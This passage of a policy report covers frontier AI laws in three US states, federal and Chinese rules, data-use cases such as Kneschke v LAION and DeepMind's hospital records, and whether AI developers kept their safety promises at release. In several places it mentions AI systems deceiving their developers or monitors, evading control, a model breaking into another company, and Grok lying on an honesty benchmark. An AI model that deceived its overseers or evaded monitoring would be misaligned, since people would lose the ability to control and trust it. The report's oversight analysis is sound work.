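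For this reason, some duties apply earlier. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights and manages risk from internal use. Every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing.

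An earlier draft would have made risk assessments of internal models public. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, later changes made the summaries of these assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in under 18 hours.

SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because the state attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework. But a developer can also change the framework, even to weaken its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

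Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The legislature narrowed the definition during drafting. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

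The Hugging Face break-in shows that an unreleased model can break into another company without clearly triggering a reporting requirement. Nobody reported injuries, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the provision on deception could plausibly apply. A lawyer would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that the deception had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

### What does "extensively" mean?

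A framework under SB 53 must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards as part of deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". New York and Illinois copied the phrase. Kwon and Casper point out that the laws of California and New York don't define "extensively", and Illinois' text doesn't either. The word might refer to how long staff have used a model, how many of them use it, how many systems it connects to or how much they rely on its work.

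These readings can give very different dates. Suppose 20 of the company's engineers try Model M on May 3, 500 people use it daily by May 17, and on June 14 it gets permission to change the company's main code without review. A developer that counted users might do its review before May 17, while one that looked at permissions might wait until June. But 20 engineers who let a model launch training runs could create more risk than 500 people who use it to write emails.

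Each developer can settle the question by putting a definition in its framework. A specific definition, such as "more than 100 users, or any permission to change production code", would give the attorney general a standard to enforce, while a vague one would let the developer argue that use is still experimental. Kwon and Casper note that a model may pass gradually from experiments to daily work, with no single moment that anyone would call deployment.

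The duty to send quarterly summaries doesn't depend on the word "extensively", but it applies to "any assessment", so a developer that hasn't yet assessed a model has nothing to send. According to Kwon and Casper, the state also can't independently check the summaries it receives, because developers don't have to include the underlying test data. As under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can also retrain a model many times between summaries and call each change minor.

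### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. The original version prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the ban with a close copy of California's law. They take effect on January 1, 2027.

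The amended text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), goes beyond SB 53 in a few ways. A large developer must file a statement with the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but not its models. The department can also write rules, including new reporting requirements. However, New York's law has no equivalent of California's protections for employees who report dangers.

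RAISE also exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI. The exemption depends on who does the research, so a company can't qualify by calling its own work research. It currently has little practical effect, because few if any universities could afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that registration and whistleblower protections begin on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later. The firm thinks the three states have in effect set a national standard, since leading developers will operate in all of them.

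| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits in 2028 |
| Large developers must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Public report on a model | By deployment | By deployment | By deployment |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or on a schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts |
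| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. All three states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

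The audit is the main innovation in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer, and can see unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports, not whether a particular model is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

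The text doesn't give a separate start date for transparency reports, so they appear to be due from January 2027. For a year, reports would have to summarize assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though large developers should already have one because of California's law.

### Three proposals for Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on September 29, 2025. It would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced models, including for scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Those that didn't comply could not deploy their models. The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". As Kwon and Casper explain, the ban would therefore not affect a company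 that only used its model internally, even if the company didn't take part as required.

The main frontier AI bill in late 2026 is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23. It adopts the states' basic timing. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), developers would publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use, to the Commerce Department. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per day, so a developer that published its report 62 days late could owe up to $62 million. In California, the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million.

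The duties would grow with the developer's size, which the bill measures by spending on AI research and development. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a large developer would need outside certification that it follows its chosen framework. A very large one would also need a licensed organization to judge whether its safety practices are adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit.

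The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The policy tracker PolicyRisk reports that an order could suspend or limit development, deployment or internal use. Provisional orders could lapse after about 45 days, while final ones would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. None of the state laws lets an official halt a model that only a company's own staff use.

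Anthropic has circulated a rival draft, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. It would have independent evaluators assess a developer and its models periodically, so the duty would not depend on a release date. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing their assessment to tell the Commerce Department. The government could block a model's "release or use" only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

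The Commerce Department would also need a court order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings, and that the court would not have to defer to either. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking the model might cause, but not the harm of leaving it in use. Evaluators could also certify themselves, which might lead them to compete by offering the least demanding audit. But Hashim prefers Anthropic's draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and the automation of AI research, all of which matter before release.

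Involving a court is defensible because an official could use emergency powers to punish a company for political reasons, and judges can act within days when they have to. But a department that has only just heard about a model will lose some of that time preparing a full case against it, when the danger is already imminent by the draft's own standard.

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 | What starts its main duties | Could it stop internal use? |
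|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Introduced in the Senate, not passed | Developing an advanced model; the ban applies at release | No |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee in the House | Deployment, with separate reports on internal use | Yes, by emergency order |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | Periodic evaluation | Apparently, by court order |

The House Energy and Commerce Committee is the lead committee for the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is still changing its draft. The company admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Hashim expects both bills to displace the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If either passed, a developer's duties could begin on different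 dates from those in the table of state laws above.

### Federal testing before release

The federal government tests some models before release, under agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Testing under these agreements starts when a developer shares a model, and the agreements don't let the government block a release.

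In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on the most powerful models. IAPP's *A view from DC* described it as a pivot toward oversight, at least on national security. An executive order can take effect much faster than a bill, but the next president can revoke it in a day, as Trump did with Biden's.

### China: when the public gets access

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The first draft, published in April 2023, also mentioned research and development in its scope, but regulators removed the reference.

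The exemption is broader than those in the EU's AI Act because it covers both scientific and commercial work. A company could run its entire business on an internal model without falling under the Measures. The Measures don't define "the public", so it is unclear whether a service for 50 selected firms would count as public. A company that sells access through an API can still fall under the rules, because the definition of a provider includes such companies.

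Once a company offers a public service, some of its duties apply to work it has already done. It must have trained the model on data from lawful sources, respected intellectual property, and obtained consent for personal information where the law requires it. A developer that ignores these rules during training because it has no product yet may be unable to launch one later.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people also need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, so in practice the regulator decides which chatbots reach the public. Under a technical document from February 2024, testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political and other forbidden content, so it provides little evidence about whether a model could escape its developer's control.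 Still, it has a pass mark, which OpenAI's rules for Astra lacked.

Providers have also had to label AI-generated content since September 2025. A national standard that took effect that November built on the 2024 document. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, but only as a general policy.

China regulates some AI research before release. Ethics rules in force since December 2023 require organizations doing sensitive AI research to have a committee review it. Some projects, including those on highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger safety or health, also need a second review by outside experts. The duty to seek review can apply before a project begins, but the rules were designed for research ethics in general and set no computing threshold for frontier models.

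### Model M under the three state laws

Suppose Model M's developer works on the model at its offices in California, New York and Illinois. Its 2026 revenue was over $500 million, so it is a large frontier developer throughout 2027.

| 2027 | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to April: training | Follow the published framework, protect the weights, report incidents | The same, and register before work continues in the state | Register and report incidents |
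| May: engineers start using the model | Review risks before "extensive" use; include any assessment in the next summary | The same | Include any assessment in the next summary |
| July: 50 firms get access | Transparency report, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation | The same | The same, with a further exception for research on the model |
| September: the public can buy access | Transparency report if July did not count, or if the model has changed substantially | The same | The same |

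If the developer sends its summaries at the end of each quarter, the first one to cover internal use of Model M would probably arrive on June 30. The engineers would have been using the model for up to two months by then, and the public would not see the summary.

Suppose that at noon on June 10, the developer learns that Model M has deceived its monitors in a way that meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident. The developer must report the incident to New York and Illinois by noon on June 13 and to California by June 25. If the deception also puts lives in imminent danger, the developer must alert a suitable authority by noon on June 11. None of the three states' laws requires the engineers to stop using the model.

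Whether the July release counts as deployment depends on why the firms have access. In the earlier example, 40 firms only try Model M on old records, while ten use it for real work, answering their customers. Giving those ten access is deployment. One such firm would be enough, because the laws refer to making a model available to "a third party". The developer must therefore publish its transparency report by the day in July when the first of those ten firms gets access, even if it calls the system a research preview.

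If all 50 firms only tried the model on old records, the developer could argue that it gave them access mainly to evaluate the model. The argument would be stronger if the contracts prohibited live use, set an end date and required the firms to report faults. It would be weaker if the firms paid by volume or were mainly deciding whether to buy the product. The laws don't specify whether such a trial counts as "evaluating the frontier model". If it does, the developer can wait until September to publish.

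If the developer published its report in July and hasn't substantially modified the model since, none of the three laws requires a new report for the public launch in September, even if Model M goes from 50 business customers to millions of users. The first audit under Illinois law would come in 2028 at the earliest, by which time the public would have been using the model for at least three months.

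## Can data collected for research be used in a product?

Some legal duties begin before a model exists, when someone collects the text, pictures or records that will be used to train it. Copyright and data protection law both make allowances for research at this stage, separately from the AI Act's research exemptions. Problems arise when a company wants to build a product from material collected for research.

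### Two exceptions for text and data mining

EU copyright law generally requires permission to copy a protected work, and a computer can't analyze a picture without copying it first. *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) therefore contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital material to find information such as patterns and trends.

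| | Research exception (Article 3) | General exception (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it? | Research organizations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
| For what? | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| Can rights holders opt out? | No | Yes, in machine-readable form if the work is online |
| How long can users keep the copies? | As long as research requires, including to verify results | As long as the mining requires |

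Both exceptions require lawful access to the work, and anything freely available online meets that requirement. A publisher can't use its contracts to prohibit mining that the research exception allows, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*.

A research organization must be nonprofit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that the state recognizes. It can work with companies and use their tools, but it doesn't qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results.

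The legislators ruled out compensation for rights holders because they expected that an exception limited to research bodies would do very little harm. That reasoning is weaker if companies end up with much of the benefit.

### Kneschke v LAION

LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg, publishes a free dataset called LAION-5B. It lists 5.85 billion images on the web, each with a link and a short description, and developers use it to train image generators. The dataset doesn't contain the images, but LAION downloaded them in 2021 so that software could check whether each description matched its picture.

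One of them was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, which LAION took from a stock agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like". Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying the photograph.

Hamburg's Regional Court dismissed the case in September 2024. The court separated three steps: making a dataset, training a model on it, and using the model to create pictures (judgment translated and discussed in Pesch, 2025). Only the making of the dataset was in dispute. The court reasoned that nobody compiling a dataset can foresee what a later model will produce, so a general intention to get AI-generated content someday could not determine whether making the dataset was lawful.

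The court found that the research exception covered LAION's download because researchers could later use the dataset to gain knowledge, even if compiling it produced none by itself. The court considered the purpose noncommercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies also used it.

Kneschke had also argued that LAION was too close to the AI industry. A co-founder and another member worked for one AI company, and in a 2021 chat the co-founder had apparently agreed to give a different company early access to a smaller dataset for $5,000. The court held that the two members' jobs did not prove their employer had decisive influence over LAION, and that nothing showed the second company did. Kneschke had the burden of proof, and outsiders rarely see a nonprofit's agreements with its funders, so this safeguard against company influence is hard to use.

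The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, upheld the result on December 10, 2025, and found that both exceptions applied, according to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025). The lower court had thought the agency's ban was probably a valid opt-out, even though it was written in ordinary language. The appeal court disagreed because Kneschke had not shown that machines could read such a sentence in the second half of 2021. According to Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026), the appeal court also considered the dataset's later use for AI training to be scientific research.

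Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard a further appeal on September 3, 2026. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge stressed that the case was only about the dataset, whether or not anyone later trained a model on it. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reported that the court was due to announce its decision on December 17. In *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, Preiss (2026) expected the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, which would delay a final answer.

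### What the case leaves open for companies

LAION-5B contains only links, so a company that wants to train on it has to download the pictures itself, which makes new copies for the company's own purpose. The Regional Court noted that research by commercial companies is still research but does not get the same privileges. Such a company would need to rely on the general exception and respect every opt-out that was valid when it made its copies.

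The date of the download matters because language models can now easily parse ordinary legal text. The agency's sentence may have had no legal effect in 2021 but could stop a company from downloading the pictures in 2026. If the owners of 1% of the pictures in LAION-5B had validly opted out by then, the company would have to skip 58.5 million of them.

Advocate General Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, supported this approach on November 3, 2026, in Like Company v Google, a case about a Hungarian publisher's complaint over the Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing indicated that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, but answered them anyway. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, his answer was that the general exception usually covers training if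 the developer avoids obvious pirate sites, doesn't bypass technical protections and respects opt-outs. Even a reservation in a website's terms of use could count as an opt-out if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to, and it may decide not to address training at all.

Respecting opt-outs may still not be enough, because models sometimes memorize parts of their training data. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT had memorized. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains that the court distinguished the case from LAION's because memorization serves no mining purpose and leaves a copy in the trained model. Pesch had similarly argued that training counts as mining but that storing almost complete works goes beyond it. So a company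 has to check how it got the data and also test the finished model for memorized works.

### The charge of "data laundering"

In *AI Data Laundering* (2022), the technology writer Andy Baio described an "academic-to-commercial pipeline" in which researchers gather and process vast amounts of material and companies then use the results commercially, often under an open-source license. He thought this division of labor let companies escape responsibility.

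The image generator Stable Diffusion was a prominent example of a product built with data collected for research. LAION compiled the dataset, academic researchers helped develop the model, and Stability AI supplied computing power and sold access through an app. A photographer who objected could sue LAION, which could invoke the research exception, or Stability AI, which had not compiled the dataset.

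Defenders of open datasets reply that the datasets serve science. Few university groups could collect and check billions of pictures themselves, and LAION's stated aim is to "democratise" machine learning research. People can also check whether a public dataset contains their own work, which they can't do with a company's private collection. The Hamburg appeal court accepted that an open-source project's results are available to everyone, including commercial developers.

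They also reply that each later use needs its own legal basis. They are legally correct, because LAION's research status doesn't pass to the next user. The research exception doesn't protect a company just because a nonprofit made the list of links.

Baio's charge is stronger as a complaint about enforcement. When several organizations each do part of the work, a photographer has to find out who copied a picture, when, and for what purpose, and companies rarely publish that information. Szpunar points out that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. But the summary may contain little about any single photograph, and it won't show whether the company checked for an opt-out before downloading it. A dated log of downloads and opt-out checks would better address this complaint.

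### Commercial purpose in American fair use

US law has no comparable mining exception, so AI developers mostly rely on fair use. Courts weigh four factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. A commercial purpose counts against fair use but doesn't rule it out.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books to train their models, although both are commercial companies. The judge in Anthropic's case treated training and keeping a library of pirated books as separate uses, and found only the training fair. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. The judge in Meta's case warned that copying books for training would often be illegal, mainly because AI-generated works could flood the market for the originals.

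An appeals court ruled the other way on September 29, 2026, in a case against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the Westlaw database to train a rival legal search tool. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI. These rulings suggest that competing with the source weakens a fair use defense more than charging money does. A research project that never competed with anyone could therefore have a good defense that a product built on the same data might lack.

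### DeepMind and 1.6 million hospital patients

In September 2015, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs several hospitals, agreed to give Google's AI company DeepMind identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind was developing Streams, an app to help doctors identify and treat acute kidney injury. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Prismall v Google* (2024), DeepMind designed the app with made-up data, then used real records to test whether it was safe and effective. Nobody asked the patients for consent, and those in the later lawsuit did not know about the transfer when it happened.

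The contract let Google and DeepMind use the records for purposes beyond patient care, including improving their future commercial prospects. That October they applied for ethics approval to use machine learning to predict kidney injury, but DeepMind did not pursue the wider project.

According to Google, the tests used data from only 200 to 300 patients. The patients' lawyers argued that DeepMind had used all 1.6 million records, and the court did not have to decide who was right. If Google's figure is correct, DeepMind received records on more than 5,000 times as many people as it needed for the tests.

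The central question was whether testing the app counted as "direct care". British hospitals can usually share a patient's records without asking if the purpose is to treat that patient. On July 3, 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, concluded that the tests were not direct care and that the hospitals had not adequately informed patients. HSF Kramer's *Google DeepMind trial failed to comply with data protection law* (2017) reports breaches of at least four data protection principles.

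The regulator had the trust sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not impose a fine. A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* notes that Streams, in live use since February, could keep using the data. DeepMind publicly admitted its mistakes.

The trust also commissioned an audit from a law firm, which concluded in May 2018 that the tests could count as direct care after all and that the trust had not breached its duty of confidence. The National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data, rejected that view of the tests. The trust could have avoided much of this dispute by using the provision in British law for sharing confidential medical information without consent in specific circumstances.

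Andrew Prismall, a former patient, sued Google and DeepMind in 2022 on behalf of all 1.6 million people. The High Court threw out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision on December 11, 2024. This kind of group lawsuit could proceed only if every member had a realistic claim, so the judges considered the weakest claim imaginable, such as that of someone who had made a brief hospital visit, had nothing sensitive in the record, and had talked publicly about the visit. Because such a person had no realistic prospect of winning, the whole case failed.

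The ruling did not approve what the hospitals and DeepMind had done. Both sides accepted that individual patients might still win if they were not too late to sue. But few people would go to court alone over a lost record. *Representative actions for mis-use of private information* (Evans, 2024) quotes the court's view that group claims of this type are "always going to be very difficult to bring".

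### Purpose limitation

The Royal Free case arose under an older British law, but the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, contains the same basic idea. Its principle of purpose limitation requires organizations to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them.

The GDPR presumes that reusing data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose it was collected for, as long as the organization has safeguards such as removing names where it can. Using health data requires an additional legal ground, which research can also provide.

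This presumption helps a hospital use treatment records in a study, but it doesn't help a company use the study's data in a product. The company has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, based on how closely the two are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data is and what harm could follow. Otherwise it generally needs new consent or a specific law that allows the use. Truly anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but medical records are hard to anonymize, and a model may memorize some of them.

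The model itself may also need checking. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also said that a company deploying someone else's model should assess whether the developer trained it on unlawfully processed data.

### Model M and a university's research model

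Suppose a European university trains a small model to read medical scans, using pictures from the web and records from a partner hospital. The developer of Model M likes the results and wants to build the same ability into its product. Before it does, it should recheck the following:

| What to recheck | Why the university's answer may not be enough |
|---|---|
| Copies of web pictures | The university could ignore opt-outs, but the company can't |
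| The university's stored copies | The exception allowed the university to keep them for research, not to supply a product |
| Ties between the two | If the company had decisive influence and preferential access, the university may never have qualified |
| Patients' records | Reuse for research was presumed compatible, but reuse in a product is not |
| The finished model | It may have memorized pictures or records |
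| Licenses | A research-only license on data or weights still binds a company that accepted it |

A failed check can be expensive because the company may have to retrain the model without the disputed data. Deleting a picture from a folder doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

The developer should also do these checks early. Data obligations begin when the purpose changes, which can be long before the product goes on sale. If the developer starts building the scan reader in March 2027, it needs a legal basis in March, even though the public can't buy Model M until September. At the Royal Free, the regulator objected to what happened during testing, before Streams was used to treat any patients.

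## Have developers kept their promises at the moment of release?

A developer's promises are easiest to check at release, because anyone can compare the launch date with the date on the safety report. In 2025, Google and OpenAI both published safety reports weeks late, and OpenAI published none for one new model. But a late report doesn't prove that the developer skipped its tests, and a model released without them may still have been safe.

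### Gemini 2.5 Pro: a model card after 22 days

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and called it experimental. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about its safety. Within days, all of Google's hundreds of millions of free users could try it.

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists Google's relevant promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art, including safety evaluation results. That October, it accepted a similar G7 code of conduct. In Seoul, it promised to be open about its risk assessments and any part that governments and other outsiders played in them.

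On April 3, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said there was no model card because the release was experimental. According to TIME, she added that Google had already run safety tests and would publish them at the production launch. The card appeared on April 16, with only a brief section on safety. On April 28, 34 days after the release, Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations. The added pages described "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

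In August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter calling the delay a breach of trust. They asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timeline, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after the release.

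PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, argues in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google broke only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That is about right, since Google promised an assessment and says it did one. Google had also promised to explain whether governments tested its models, and the group's stronger charge is that it would not say whether they had tested this one, even when reporters asked directly.

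Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, said the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card might be thin because Google had not finished its tests, or because it had finished them but decided to hold back the results until a wider release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) report his comments in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, along with Google's reply that any suggestion of a broken commitment was "inaccurate". The date of each test would have shown which explanation was correct.

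### Deep research and GPT-4.1: a late report and a missing one

OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in February 2025. It published the system card 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. OpenAI said it had done rigorous safety testing before the launch.

In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and announced that it would not publish a safety report, because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, beat it on many benchmarks. The decision fits the White House promise fairly well, because that promise covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. OpenAI's reason is less convincing as an argument about risk. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety evaluation had found some risks, though below the level that would have blocked its release.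 Without a report, outsiders couldn't tell whether GPT-4.1 had moved closer to that level.

CyberScoop reported that SplxAI, which specializes in attacking AI systems, tested GPT-4.1 and found it three times as likely as its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow intentional misuse. This result is a reason to want a report, but it comes from a single company, and a model can be easy to misuse without being able to cause a catastrophe.

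OpenAI did publish reports on time for other models that spring, including o3 and o4-mini. The late and missing reports got most of the press coverage, so a list of known failures can't show how often developers publish late or not at all.

### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute over one row of a table

OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, with a long system card. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out a safeguard that its *Preparedness Framework* requires at that level. If the allegation is true, OpenAI may also have broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks.

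The disputed text is in a table in the framework, where the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of any model rated High in cybersecurity. The neighboring column describes the risk that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring and isolation "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of steps, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The critics apply the safeguards column as written, while OpenAI interprets it as covering only models that also have this autonomy.

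OpenAI calls its own wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) and promises to clarify it. The company also says it has no evidence of long-range autonomy in the model, so on its reading no further safeguards were due. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

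A critic of the 2025 framework noticed the ambiguity long before this model existed, so OpenAI did not invent it for this release. But another table in the *Preparedness Framework* weakens OpenAI's reading. That table already requires a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any area. If the cybersecurity row also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little.

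OpenAI's reading also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and the company says it has no robust test for that. It relied on substitute tests and expert judgment. The system card contains evidence on both sides:

- **For autonomy.** Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours.
- **Against it.** The security company Irregular gave the model a set of multistage attack scenarios, and it solved none of them.

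OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. Its position is hardest to defend on autonomy, where its tests were weaker and it did not take the same precaution.

If the safeguards were due, OpenAI probably didn't have them. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. Any breach would have begun before the launch, when employees started using the model on a large scale.

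California's attorney general declined in February to confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the clause appears to have been published since. OpenAI is therefore the only body that has decided how its own clause should be interpreted.

### A number that xAI missed

Watchdogs have found similar problems at other companies. In the Midas Project article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes a case much less open to interpretation. In August 2025, xAI adopted a 50% limit on how often its models could lie on an honesty benchmark. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that benchmark. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with coding agents, because they act on their own. A later model, Grok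 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit.

Google's case from February 2026 is less clear. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. An updated version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that users had been running the new model for seven days without any published evaluation. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial.

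The companies in these cases decided for themselves whether a burdensome duty applied. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in. An outsider would find it hard to tell, because a developer that gave in would publish much the same statement as one whose model really lacked the capabilities.

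### What the scorecards measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing, models and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may have occurred because the index added questions and companies. Because the index measures disclosure, a company could score well by fully describing an unsafe model.

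For its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute asks outside experts to grade companies on safety more broadly. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies did worse. These grades combine many judgments, including some about policies and plans, so they don't show how often a company kept a particular promise.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang and colleagues, comes closest to a compliance study. It scores 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed guide based on the 2023 commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. But a company that protects its weights well and discloses nothing about it would also score zero, so a zero doesn't prove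 that a company's protection is poor.

Nobody has done a comparable check of every major release against the developer's own framework. Gallagher cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which found that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

### Late reports, missing tests and unsafe releases

| Model | When did the safety report appear? | Did tests come first? | Is there evidence that the release was unsafe? |
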